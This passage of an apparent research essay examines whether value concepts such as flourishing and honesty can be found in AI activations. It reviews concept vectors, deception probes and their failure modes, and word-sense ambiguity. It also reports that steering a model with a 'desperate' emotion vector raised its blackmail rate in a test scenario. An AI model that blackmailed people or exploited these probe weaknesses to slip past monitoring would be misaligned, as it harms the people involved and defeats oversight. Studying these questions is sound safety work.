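He could recover much of it by choosing different examples and a different baseline. He asked the model questions such as "Is $S_3$ an abelian group?" and recorded the activations at the object's name. He then computed a direction by subtracting the average for related objects that aren't instances of the concept from the average for objects that are. The model processes words in order, so these activations come before "abelian group" and the direction can't depend on the concept's name. The table gives the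 AUC for recognising instances in the larger model, with each range covering several layers.

| Source of the direction | Texts about an object | Statements "x is a c" | Questions "Is x a c?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the concept | 0.54–0.59 | 0.45–0.67 | 0.44–0.52 |
| Statements "x is a c" | 0.55–0.76 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.60–0.70 |
| Questions "Is x a c?" | 0.73–0.89 | 0.66–0.73 | 0.82–0.89 |

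Even the question directions failed on the hardest cases, Gangloff's six pairs like the whole numbers and $S_3$. In texts about those objects, the directions got at most two of the six pairs right.

For flourishing, the equivalent baseline would be texts about people whose lives go badly. Suppose a text about a thriving village produces activity of 3 for the topic and 4 for flourishing itself, or (3, 4). A report on a failing village produces (3, 0), and a text about tax returns produces (0, 0). Subtracting the tax text's activity from the thriving village's leaves the vector (3, 4), and the failing-village report scores 3 × 3 = 9 on it. Subtracting the report's activity instead leaves (0, 4), and the report scores 0.

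This requires someone to decide which villages are thriving. Mathematicians agree on which groups are abelian, but people who disagree about what a good life is would choose different examples and probably get different vectors.

Gangloff's work also shows that injection test results are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Adding a mathematical concept vector to a model hardly changed what it wrote, mostly because the vector was nearly at right angles to the direction that best makes the model write the concept's name. The two directions were several times better aligned for emotions. A vector may therefore fail the test because it detects a concept without making the model write about it, or pass mainly because it makes the model write the word.

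### Probes for honesty and deception

Many safety researchers have tried to find a direction for lying in a model's activations, so that they can detect when it lies. A common method starts from the words "honest" and "deceptive". *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same statement in both cases, such as one about the blue whale. They train a probe on the activations to distinguish the two cases, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the statement turns out to be true.

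This procedure doesn't require the model to deceive anyone, since it has just read an instruction about deception and is repeating a fact about whales. Natarajan and colleagues believe the probe picks up an intention to deceive, but it might pick up the instruction instead. In a control from the 2026 study *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes could still separate instructions to be honest from instructions to lie when the response contained no claim, and so nothing to lie about.

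Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of instruction prompts accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of facts. On a set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Prompts written about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Such probes also often flag fiction and role-play, where the story may involve deception but the model isn't deceiving anyone.

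von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built cases that separate lying from what usually accompanies it. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character who would get them wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant says. Then they put both answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed just by recognising the prompt.

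In another test, the true answer broke an instruction and the false one obeyed it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". The table gives the AUC of four probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| How the researchers made the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
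|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" against "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| True and false facts, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows score well only when the prompt reveals the answer. Their very low scores in the last column suggest that they learned something closer to "this follows instructions" than "this is true".

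Probing with the question "Are you being deceptive?" comes closest to finding a concept by its name. The probe's inventors had already reversed its sign to fit their results, but it still ranked the answers mostly the wrong way round in the easiest test.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the bottom row on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and included cases where the model had been instructed to answer wrongly. Like Gangloff's near misses, these examples separate the property from the features that usually occur with it. A fairly small change in the examples helped a lot, which is encouraging.

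But someone has to think of the companions in advance. In a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's special tests, including the one with the brackets, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something other than what those tests covered caused the low score, and the researchers don't yet know what it was.

A probe with a good AUC can also have a serious problem with false alarms. The probe for falsified reports in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUC of 0.979 on the records of AI agents at work. When the researchers set it to flag 2 percent of harmless turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the cases, but at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set their probe to flag 1 percent of ordinary text. Its median balanced accuracy across the models they tested was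 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers let through. Even a rate of 1 percent produces 10,000 false alarms over a million harmless turns.

### "Someone deceives" and "I am deceiving"

Even a perfect concept of deception might not give designers the value they want, because a machine that watches Alice deceive Bob learns "someone deceives" rather than "I am deceiving". Byrnes calls this the first-person problem.

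The difference matters because a machine that simply wants there to be less deception might tell one lie to prevent two frauds. Byrnes wants early AGIs to consider a bad outcome much worse if they caused it than if they had nothing to do with it. He expects this to make them cautious and inclined to do nothing when in doubt. They also couldn't easily escape responsibility by delegating, since, as Byrnes points out, somebody who builds a robot that robs a bank has still done something wrong.

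The direct solution is to let the machine act and have people label what it does. Byrnes finds this frightening, partly because the actions might be dangerous. People also can't label lies they don't notice, so the machine could learn that getting caught is bad without learning that lying is bad.

One reader suggested showing the machine labelled videos of itself, so that it would learn to recognise when "AI Joe" is being honest, and then learn that it is AI Joe. But the reader defines honesty by what people who watched Joe would say about him, which seems to bring back the same difficulty, since a successful liar looks honest to those watching. Byrnes wrote his long series on how people model themselves partly to find a better answer, but he ended up with a vague idea and little hope that it would work.

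Research on emotions in language models gives some evidence about how far a concept learned from other people carries over to oneself. Anthropic extracted its emotion vectors from stories about fictional characters. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that the researchers looked for emotion representations specific to the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation, and found no significant ones. The model had one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other party's, and it used both sets for the Assistant, users and people in stories.

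Although these vectors are drawn from descriptions of other people, they can guide the model's own behaviour. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in its way. In one scenario, according to Gangloff, the rate of blackmail rose from 22 to 72 percent. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports a milder effect with a different model and method, in which adding an emotion's direction gave the text the intended emotion 91.22 percent of the time.

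It doesn't follow that the model has the emotion. Williams compares the model to an actor, who keeps track of a character's pain without being in pain. In one test, the Anthropic researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for a sore back. As the dose became dangerous, the model's activity moved along an axis that runs from pleasant to unpleasant emotions. The message named no emotion, so the model was responding to more than emotional words. But the activity might have represented the user's situation, the alarm that a helpful reply should express, or something that works like alarm in the model itself.

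*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that the vectors alter the model's output without causing the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals.

The first-person problem is much the same whichever view is right. If a brain-like AGI also used one representation for its own deception and everyone else's, the designers couldn't make only its own deception unattractive by changing the valence of that representation. In Byrnes's model, the machine drops thoughts with low valence, so it might be equally reluctant to lie and to notice that a supplier was cheating its owner. To avoid this, the designers would have to find the combination of "deceiving" with "I". No phrase in a video reliably evokes that combination in the listener, because when a character says "I am lying to you", "I" refers to the character.

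The same is true of other values about the machine's own conduct, such as being helpful, following instructions and not manipulating people, so a name is a poor way to find them.

### How much checking would be enough

Byrnes proposed checking the units by looking at when they are active and what they connect to. Most of the tests in the first table concern when they are active, and looking at connections could add to this. Units that mainly drive the machine's speech probably have more to do with the words, while units that draw on what it knows about people's health, work and friendships probably have more to do with the thing.

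In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes still thinks interpretability could be one component of a plan, despite four doubts: some entries may be impossible to describe, there may be millions of them, they keep changing, and a firm that stops to examine them may fall behind.

These doubts apply most strongly to plans to read a machine's whole mind. If one entry took an hour to check, a million would take a person about 500 working years. The flourishing plan needs a thorough check of only one entry, and people chose that entry because they already have a word for it. But checking its connections adds work, because the designers can't interpret a connection without knowing something about the units at the other end.

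Automation could reduce the effort. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) gave a small language model a store of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, the model looks up similar ones, proposes a concept they share, subtracts it and searches again. This approach listed the main concepts in a passage more completely than a sparse autoencoder, the method that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and it needed no training.

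It did badly on summaries of laws at first because the store contained few legal documents, and it improved after the researchers added some. Similarly, if a store has no examples of quiet, contented lives, researchers using it might not see that the units respond to them.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested their method on "hard negatives", texts that are on the same subject as a concept but don't include it. For the concept of references to JSON, a common data format, the hard negatives were programs that handle data but never refer to JSON. The method did better on these than another language model trained specifically to interpret activations. This test is closer to what Byrnes needs than one with unrelated texts, but a reference to JSON is itself a kind of mention. For flourishing, the hard negatives would be texts that constantly mention it but in which nobody flourishes.

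Continual learning seems to me the most serious of the four doubts. The models in these experiments didn't learn during the tests, so a result would still hold days later. A brain-like AGI would go on learning after the designers had approved its units. Byrnes describes how the world model might drift until a frozen assessor picked out something random. Passing every test before release would therefore be weak evidence about the machine a year later.

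The designers could run a fixed set of test scenes every night. This would take about the same effort however large the world model grew, and they would have to pause the machine for a proper examination only when the results changed, which would also make the competitive pressure easier to bear. I think this is worth doing, and much better than trusting the units because they once responded to the right phrase. But the scenes would test only the situations that someone had thought to include, and a machine that keeps learning will eventually consider plans for ways of living that didn't exist when the designers chose the scenes.

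## When the name has several senses

All the tests so far rely on the assumption that "human flourishing" has one meaning. But many of the words people use for what they value have several meanings. If a phrase means different things in different clips, the designers may find activity that represents a blend of the meanings, or mainly the most common one, which may not be the one they intended.

### Homonymy, polysemy, vagueness and dispute

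A word can leave its meaning open in at least four ways.

| | Ordinary example | Value word | What the designers would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonymy: one form with unrelated senses | The "bank" of a river and a "bank" that lends money | A "fair" with a carousel and a "fair" verdict | Leave out clips with the wrong sense |
| Polysemy: one word with related senses | A "school" as a building and as an institution | "Happiness" as a mood and as a life that goes well | Choose a sense and check that the other hasn't come with it |
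| Vagueness: one sense without a sharp boundary | A wide cup or a narrow bowl | A patient's return to "health" | Decide what to do about borderline cases |
| Dispute: disagreement about what the word properly covers | Whether a tomato is a "vegetable" | Whether a country with no war but a feared secret police is at "peace" | Decide whose view to follow |

Homonyms are mostly historical accidents, and anyone who knows English could sort clips about fairs with carousels from clips about fair verdicts. The senses of a polysemous word develop from one another. People call the building a school because the institution meets there, and someone who says "the school was wonderful" may not have either sense definitely in mind.

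Vagueness is probably the least serious of the four for Byrnes's plan. William Labov found in the 1970s that people disagreed more about odd-shaped vessels than about typical cups and bowls, as Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. But a machine can value health as a matter of degree without deciding the exact day a patient becomes healthy.

Disputes over how a word should be applied are harder to resolve. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes should be taxed as vegetables, since that is what people ordinarily call them, whatever botanists say. The two sides could have agreed on every fact about tomatoes. Similarly, the designers could look inside the machine and learn whether it applies "peace" to the country with the secret police, but they wouldn't learn from that whether it should.

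### How the commonest sense takes over

Homonymy and polysemy have a mathematical consequence that researchers first worked out for static word embeddings, with their single vector per word. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used the example of "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening. Suppose somebody went through a huge collection of text, marked each "tie" with its sense, and trained a separate vector for each one. The researchers proved that, under a simple model of how people produce text, the ordinary vector for a word with two senses approaches a weighted sum of the separate ones:

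$v \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}\, v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2}\, v_2$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the vectors for the two senses, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the number of times each sense occurs. In the model, a word's vector depends on the average of the words around it. If "tie" means clothing in 90 percent of its uses in the text, 90 percent of that average comes from sentences about clothing.

To test this, Arora and colleagues made artificial homonyms by replacing random pairs of words with a single new word per pair, then trained vectors for the new words. With ten pairs, these vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the ones the formula predicted. The similarity was still above 0.7 when about 90 percent of the vocabulary had been merged. Random pairs have little meaning in common, so this is better evidence about words with unrelated senses, like "bank", than about words with related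 senses, like "happiness". In a second test, on real words with several senses, they built the sense vectors from dictionary entries. The fit was looser but still much better than chance.

Modern language models compute new activations for every occurrence of a word, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But anyone who averages those activations over many occurrences brings the problem back. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of Byrnes's clips in which the speaker means each sense, and $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_2$ are the machine's average activity in those clips, then the overall average is

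$\bar h = p_1 \bar h_1 + p_2 \bar h_2$

This is simple arithmetic and holds for any machine, brain-like or not. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because neither sense of the word is in the baseline clips.

Suppose the designers want people to have lives that go well, and they search for this concept with the word "happiness". But in 80 percent of the clips (a made-up figure), the speaker means a good mood.

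| | Pleasant mood | General approval | Health, friends and work over many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mood sense (80% of clips) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The sense of a life going well (20%) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average over all the clips** | 3.2 | 3 | 0.8 |

The average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the mood sense and only 0.55 to the sense the designers wanted. As before, the machine scores a plan by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first plan gives a village a drug that keeps everybody cheerful while the school and the clinic close, which produces activity of (5, 2, 0). The second improves the school and the clinic, which takes years of tiring work, and produces (1, 3, 5). On the average vector, the first plan scores 22 and the second 16.2. On the vector for a life going well, the first would score 6 and the second 29.

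Polysemy is more dangerous here than homonymy. Frequency would distort a homonym just as badly, but someone would probably notice. If the designers searched for "fair" and looked at what else activated the units they found, they would see candyfloss and ticket booths. With "happiness" they would see weddings, laughter and a child with a new puppy, which all look right. Both senses of "happiness" include a good deal of general approval, so the mixture seems to be a single sensible concept.

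It is also harder to repair, because the two senses overlap. If they were at right angles, as unrelated senses nearly are, the designers could subtract everything in the direction of the unwanted sense and keep the other intact. Doing this to the average in the table removes too much. It leaves roughly (−0.3, 0.4, 0.8), so the machine would count people's good moods slightly against a plan.

The designers also wouldn't have the first two rows of the table. They would have only the average, and Arora and colleagues point out that a vector is the sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. The researchers got around this by comparing words. The clothing sense of "tie" should have something in common with "jacket" and "shoe", so they looked for about 2,000 directions that could be combined, at most five at a time, to build the vector of every word in the vocabulary. For "tie" they got clothing,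 sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, by mistake, opera singers. When they mixed a word's true senses with false ones, the method picked out the true ones about as well as non-native English speakers did. So averaging doesn't destroy the senses, but recovering them takes information about many other words.

### What context separates

People rarely confuse the animal and computer senses of "mouse", because the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. A language model also uses context, adding information from earlier words to a word's activations layer by layer. The activations for "mouse" start out the same in "the cat chased the mouse" and "I put new batteries in the mouse", but become different in later layers.

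Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed this process through three models of very different sizes. They used more than 150 pairs of sentences with homonyms and around 90 with words that have acquired a newer, related sense, such as "cloud". In all three models, the activations for the two uses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more similar, but the next-word predictions differed most at the very end. Swapping the late activations between two sentences changed the predictions accordingly, so the model was still using the distinction even though cosine similarity showed less of it. A designer who compared vectors only in a late layer could wrongly conclude that a model had merged two senses.

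Some of the measured distance is probably unrelated to senses. One of the sentences was "The bank of the river was muddy", and these models process text from left to right, so the activations at "bank" can't reflect the word "river". Researchers who use context to select a sense in such a model have to put the context before the word or record the activations after the context has appeared.

Even when context separates the uses of a word, this may only be because the word's vector contains information about nearby words. *CoRe* (2026) describes a test on picture captions in which "trunk" counts as an elephant's if the caption mentions an elephant, and as a car's if it mentions a car or luggage. A model could pass if its vector for "trunk" included a little of "elephant", so the paper treats good separation as a sign that the vector absorbs its context. If the designers searched for "happiness"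 only in conversations between old people looking back on their lives, they might find the right sense of the word mixed with the concept of old age.

Sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature, are another way to separate senses. Ideally, each sense of a word would have its own feature. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards. They took 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, and looked at which feature was most active at that word.

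For "space", the strongest feature largely matched the intended sense. When the sentence was about astronauts walking in space, the strongest feature made the model more likely to write "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When it was about the space between someone's teeth, the strongest feature favoured "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The match was worse for "ball" in the sense of a dance. The strongest feature favoured "oons" and "park", which turn "ball" into "balloons" and "ballpark", so it seems to have more to do with the letters than with dancing.

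The features generally distinguished senses better than the raw activations did, and they did better from about the sixth of the model's twelve layers onwards. Larger dictionaries also helped, up to a point. But uses of a word in the same sense should also share a feature. An autoencoder that switched its features on at random would almost always give different senses different features, because it would hardly ever give any two sentences the same one. In the flourishing plan, if one sense is split across several features, the designers could find a feature for flourishing in speeches and miss another for flourishing in family life.

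Someone also has to decide which uses of a word share a sense. The researchers' data treats an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between a man's teeth as one meaning, which is reasonable, though another dictionary might separate them. The choice hardly matters for "space", but a similar choice about "happiness" would determine the machine's purpose.

### Word senses in the brain

Byrnes's machine would learn roughly as a brain does, so evidence from people may be more relevant to it. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients listened to sentences, and the researchers sorted the words into nine groups, including food, animals, actions and family. Forty-eight neurons responded selectively to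 one or two groups.

To separate meaning from sound, the researchers compared pairs such as "sun" and "son", which sound identical, with pairs such as "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same group. Across 115 neurons, activity differed more between words that sounded identical than between words from the same group. Activity therefore depended more on what the words meant in their sentences than on how they sounded. When seven of the patients heard the same words in a random order, without the context of sentences, the selectivity of the relevant neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19, where 1 means that a neuron responds to a single group.

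This suggests that designers should record the machine while it hears whole sentences, not the phrase by itself. It is much weaker evidence that designers could tell related senses apart, because the sun and a son have almost nothing in common and the word groups were very broad. "Happy" was in the same group as "hurt" and "sad", so a neuron that responded to the whole group wouldn't distinguish happiness from misery, let alone one sense of happiness from another. Jamali and colleagues leave open how the brain represents finer distinctions.

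Hoffman and Tamm (2020), in *Barking up the right tree*, found something similar with brain imaging. The pattern of activity in part of the temporal lobe differed between "bark" after "tree" and "bark" after "dog". But "bark" is another homonym, and these studies provide little evidence about words with closely related senses, which are the important case for values.

### What people mean by "happy"

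Psychologists generally define happiness as feeling good most of the time, seldom feeling bad and being satisfied with one's life. Philosophers such as Aristotle meant something more demanding, a life that really is good. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues asked which of these is closer to the ordinary concept.

In one experiment, people read about Sarah, a nurse at a children's hospital who loves her job, feels good nearly every day and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she gives the sick children vitamins, and in the other she poisons them. The researchers kept only people who accepted that the character felt good and was satisfied, then asked how much they agreed that she was happy, on a scale from 1 to 7. Across Sarah and two similar characters, the good versions averaged 6.34 and the bad ones 5.44. Experts on happiness answered in much the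 same way as everyone else, although their field's definition leaves morality out.

Another experiment changed the wording of the question. The good characters scored 6.59 for "is happy" and the bad ones 5.87, but for "feels good" the scores were 6.60 and 6.57. The characters' morality therefore affected the scores for "is happy" much more than those for "feels good", even though the two phrases look nearly interchangeable.

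The researchers also checked whether any misfortune would have the same effect. People who knew nothing about a character's mood thought she was less happy if she was poor or had a terrible job. Once they learned she felt good and was satisfied, that difference almost disappeared, but the difference between good and bad characters remained large. Phillips and colleagues conclude that moral value is one of the criteria in the ordinary concept of happiness. They admit that the effect can't simply grow with how immoral a person is, because people rated a violent white supremacist as happier than somebody who was merely shallow and dishonest.

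Kneer and Haybron (2023) dispute this conclusion in a draft paper, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*. They reexamined the data from people who had seen both versions of a character and found that 67 percent had rated the two as equally happy. The average difference in that part of the experiment was 0.85 points. If both figures describe the same people, the remaining third must have rated the two versions about 2.6 points apart on average. The overall average would then match almost nobody's ratings, much as a single vector for a word with two senses can fall between them and match neither.

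They also think that some people who gave different ratings were guessing about the characters' psychology. One character was an uncle who abused his niece, and several people wrote that such a man must be sick or secretly miserable, whatever the story said. Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote stories about wrongdoing that the character's own society approved of. In one, a cruel slaveholder in the American South of the early 1800s and an admirable doctor each have a close family, interesting hobbies and no trouble sleeping. About four in five people rated the good and bad characters as equally happy, and about the same share said, when asked directly, that they don't mean anything moral by "happy".

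Kneer and Haybron seem to be right about most speakers. But a minority of between a fifth and a third is large enough to influence what a machine learns from people's speech. If the machine's concept of happiness included being a decent person, it might conclude that a cheerful swindler has little happiness to protect, or try to make him happier by reforming him. Some designers might welcome that, but they should know about it before they set the valence.

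Byrnes has good reason to replace "happiness" with "flourishing", since this avoids most of the confusion with moods. But it doesn't settle the moral question. Kneer and Haybron explain that philosophers commonly use "flourishing" and "well-being" for what is good for a person, and have disagreed since Plato about whether a wicked person can have it.

### Differences between speakers

People also mean different things by words that nobody argues about. Marti and colleagues asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88 percent of the time, so they weren't guessing. But two people picked at random agreed only half the time. From the answers, the researchers estimate that a common concept has at least ten to thirty variants in the population. On most questions, people expected about two thirds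 of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

These results are less alarming than they sound, because the study measured what people associate with a concept, and associations can vary a great deal without changing what the word refers to. Someone who thinks a penguin is rather like a whale will still point to the same bird as everyone else.

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to define nine everyday things, including a plant, a jacket and a game, and turned each definition into a vector with a language model that places similar sentences close together. Definitions of broad categories such as "plant" varied more than definitions of narrow ones such as "rose". In a separate task, each person chose which of two examples fitted the concept better, such as an oak in a forest or an orchid in a pot. A person's own definition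 predicted the choice 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for a randomly chosen stranger's. Either differences in how people understand a concept hardly affect which examples they choose, or short definitions don't capture those differences well.

Neither study included a value word. Flourishing is a very broad category, so people's ideas of it probably vary at least as much as their ideas of a plant. Disagreements about flourishing are also harder to settle than disagreements about penguins, because there is no agreed example to look at.

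A machine that learns from many speakers who use the name in different senses might form a single concept that blends their meanings, weighted by how much each speaker talks. Or it could learn what each speaker means by the name, which would help it predict what that person says next. The second machine would understand people better, but the designers would still get the blend if they played it clips of a hundred speakers and averaged the activity.

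### Context, synonyms and translations

The simplest remedy is to choose clips in which the context makes the sense clear. Sometimes one extra word is enough. *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, a summary of several years of informal surveys, suggests that people use "happy" mainly for a state of mind but that "happy life" is closer to well-being. The designers could then search for "a happy life" and use a baseline of phrases like "a long life" and "a busy life" to remove what "life" contributes by itself. They should also vary the settings of the clips, so that the machine doesn't learn old age or any other single setting along with the sense. What remains the same across settings will mostly be part of the sense itself, such as the idea of many years taken together.

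Good context also changes the weights. In the earlier example, the designers could raise the share of clips with the intended sense from 20 to 90 percent by removing most of the clips about moods. The average would then be (0.4, 3, 3.6), which gives the clinic a score of 27.4 and the drug a score of 8. So the clips needn't be perfect. But somebody has to judge each one, and speakers don't always have a single sense in mind.

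Another approach is to use several near-synonyms. *CALE* (2025) describes a word sense as a pointer to a concept, and different words can have senses that point to the same concept. "Wellbeing", "thriving" and "welfare" each have unwanted meanings, such as spa treatments, healthy houseplants and state benefits. Averaging over many names weakens these meanings, just as it weakens each name's sound, but it keeps whatever all the names share, including anything unwanted. Near-synonyms can also agree in most situations but differ in the one that matters, as "is happy" and "feels good" do.

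Translation works very well for separating homonyms, because unrelated meanings that share a spelling in one language rarely share one in another. French uses "foire" for a fair with stalls and "juste" for a fair verdict. Translation works less well for polysemy, because a connection between two ideas that seems natural in one language often seems natural in others. French "école" and German "Schule" can both mean either a building or an institution. A translation can also add new senses. German "Glück", for example, means luck as well as happiness. Translation removes almost none of the vagueness or dispute around a word like "peace", since German speakers also disagree about what peace is.

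People who write in different languages may have learned to admire different lives, so the designers can't assume that a model will find a common meaning of "the good life" by itself. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge's name in many languages, but those names all refer to the same object. If the designers use several languages, they should give each equal weight, since an average over all available clips would mostly reflect whichever language has the most.

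### Keeping only what the names share

Averaging weakens an unwanted meaning without removing it. A stricter method is to keep only what all the names have in common. For each component, the designers take the lowest value that it has under any of the names:

$m_j = \min(v_{1j}, v_{2j}, \dots, v_{nj})$

Here $v_{ij}$ is component $j$ of the vector for name $i$. The following example again uses made-up numbers and assumes that the designers have already separated the activity into meaningful components, which is difficult.

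| | Health | Close relationships | Running one's own life | Spa treatments | State benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flourishing" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wellbeing" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "Welfare" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | 3.3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **What all three share** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter method removes the spas and the benefits completely, but it also removes running one's own life, which only "flourishing" included. A machine with this target would keep people healthy and in good company, but nothing in the target would count against making all their decisions for them.

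The average keeps self-direction, but at the same strength as spa treatments. Each of the three components has a 3 under one name and nothing under the other two, so no calculation on these numbers could show that one is an important part of a good life and the others are stray associations.

Keeping only the part that all the names share removes noise when every name carries everything the designers want and each has different faults. When each name describes the value only partially, it also removes some of the value, and more is lost as names are added. Value words are often partial descriptions, because people have different reasons for choosing one over another. Suppose each name has a 90 percent chance of including a given part of the value, independently of the other names. With ten names, that part has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving. Only what every such word conveys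 reliably survives, and that may be little more than approval.

"What they share" can also mean either the features common to both senses or the cases on which the speakers agree. Suppose one speaker calls a person happy if she feels good, while another also requires her to be decent. They disagree about the poisoner, who feels good but isn't decent. A machine that kept the shared feature, feeling good, would count her as happy, while one that kept only the cases both speakers call happy would leave her out.

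The designers could apply the second idea to plans by keeping the vectors separate and judging each plan by its lowest score. In the earlier example, the drug scores 26 on the mood sense of "happiness" and 6 on the sense of a life going well, while the clinic scores 13 and 29. The drug's lowest score is 6 and the clinic's is 13, so the clinic ranks higher. Nobody has to choose between the senses, and no part of either is lost. This seems better than combining everything into one vector when the name has two or three reasonable meanings.

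Taking the lowest score has drawbacks, though. It doesn't fit Byrnes's weighted-average model of valence, so it would need an extra mechanism. With many names, one bad vector could also block almost everything. If the clips for "welfare" were mostly about state benefits, the machine would reject a good plan for a clinic because it didn't improve anyone's benefits. The designers would still have to decide which names should have a veto, and they would need more than a name to determine that self-direction belongs in the target and massages don't.

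## Definitions, and what fixes the thing a word refers to

A definition can include what a name leaves out. Designers who want flourishing to cover self-direction but not massages could write "people who are healthy, have close relationships and run their own lives", and look for the activity this description evokes. The description doesn't contain the words "human flourishing", so their sound and spelling can't get into the result as they do in a search by name. The description also avoids the name's ambiguity, though its own words may be ambiguous.

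But the machine has to get from the description to the right concept, and it has to understand the words in the description.

### The reverse dictionary

A reverse dictionary takes a definition and returns the word it defines. Given "a small very thin pancake", it should return "crepe". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used this task to look for concepts in 15 open language models. Each prompt contained some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new description and an arrow. The researchers checked which word the model produced next. They also recorded its activations at the last arrow, after it had processed the whole description but before it produced a word.

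Most of the descriptions came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects that people can easily name. The models did much better once they had seen three examples, and stopped improving at around 12 to 24. Without any examples, their accuracy was 25.2 percent lower on average. On 200 descriptions from an earlier study, Llama 2 13B found the word 74 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an older model trained for the task. Shuffling the words of each description lowered performance by only 18 percent, so the models seem to rely more on which words occur than on how they fit together.

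The activations at the arrow contain much information about the object. The researchers compared them with the average for each category, such as animals or food, and sorted objects correctly about 90 percent of the time, versus 78 percent with static word embeddings. They could also infer features such as whether something lives under water, though they were better at inferring encyclopedic facts than visual features.

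Lindsey's concept vectors may partly represent a readiness to write about a word, and a comparison by Xu and colleagues bears on this doubt. They also gave the models prompts where each word was followed by an arrow and the same word again. The model is about to write "crepe" whether the prompt describes a crepe or repeats the word, but after the repeated words, sorting the activations by category was only about 60 to 85 percent accurate. So the activations after a description contain more than a readiness to write the name.

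A larger study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), focused on Llama 3 70B, whose accuracy rose from 79.51 percent with one example to 89.45 percent with 24. The researchers then tried to mislead the model by pairing a description with a wrong label, such as a random word, and asking about the same description again. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the right word.

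The examples also had little effect on how the concepts were related to each other. The researchers measured the similarity between every pair of concepts. The pattern they got with one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern they got with 120, and with 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. A description therefore gives a concept roughly the same position relative to the model's other concepts, whatever else is in the prompt.

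This place is fairly close to where a person would put the concept. Similarities between the model's activations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how alike two concepts are, compared with 0.46 for static embeddings. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the activations predicted their choice 52.4 percent of the time. Chance is 33 percent, and no method could be expected to exceed about 68 percent, because people disagree. The model did worst when the choice depended on colour or texture.

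Flourishing is harder to identify from a definition than an object such as a crepe. Both studies relied mainly on objects. The later one also tried less concrete words from another dictionary, but Xu and colleagues leave a full study of abstract concepts to future work. Both studies also used definitions of things whose names nobody disputes. And a description of a hedgehog is still text about a hedgehog, so success at this task doesn't show whether the model's representation is of the animal or of the topic.

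They warn that a language model doesn't necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text. This matters a great deal for Byrnes's plan. If a machine used one pattern of activity to solve dictionary clues and another to plan a clinic, attaching a valence to the first would do little to change its plans. The designers would need to check that the activity they found with a definition also occurs when the machine is doing other tasks.

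### Single units and composite thoughts

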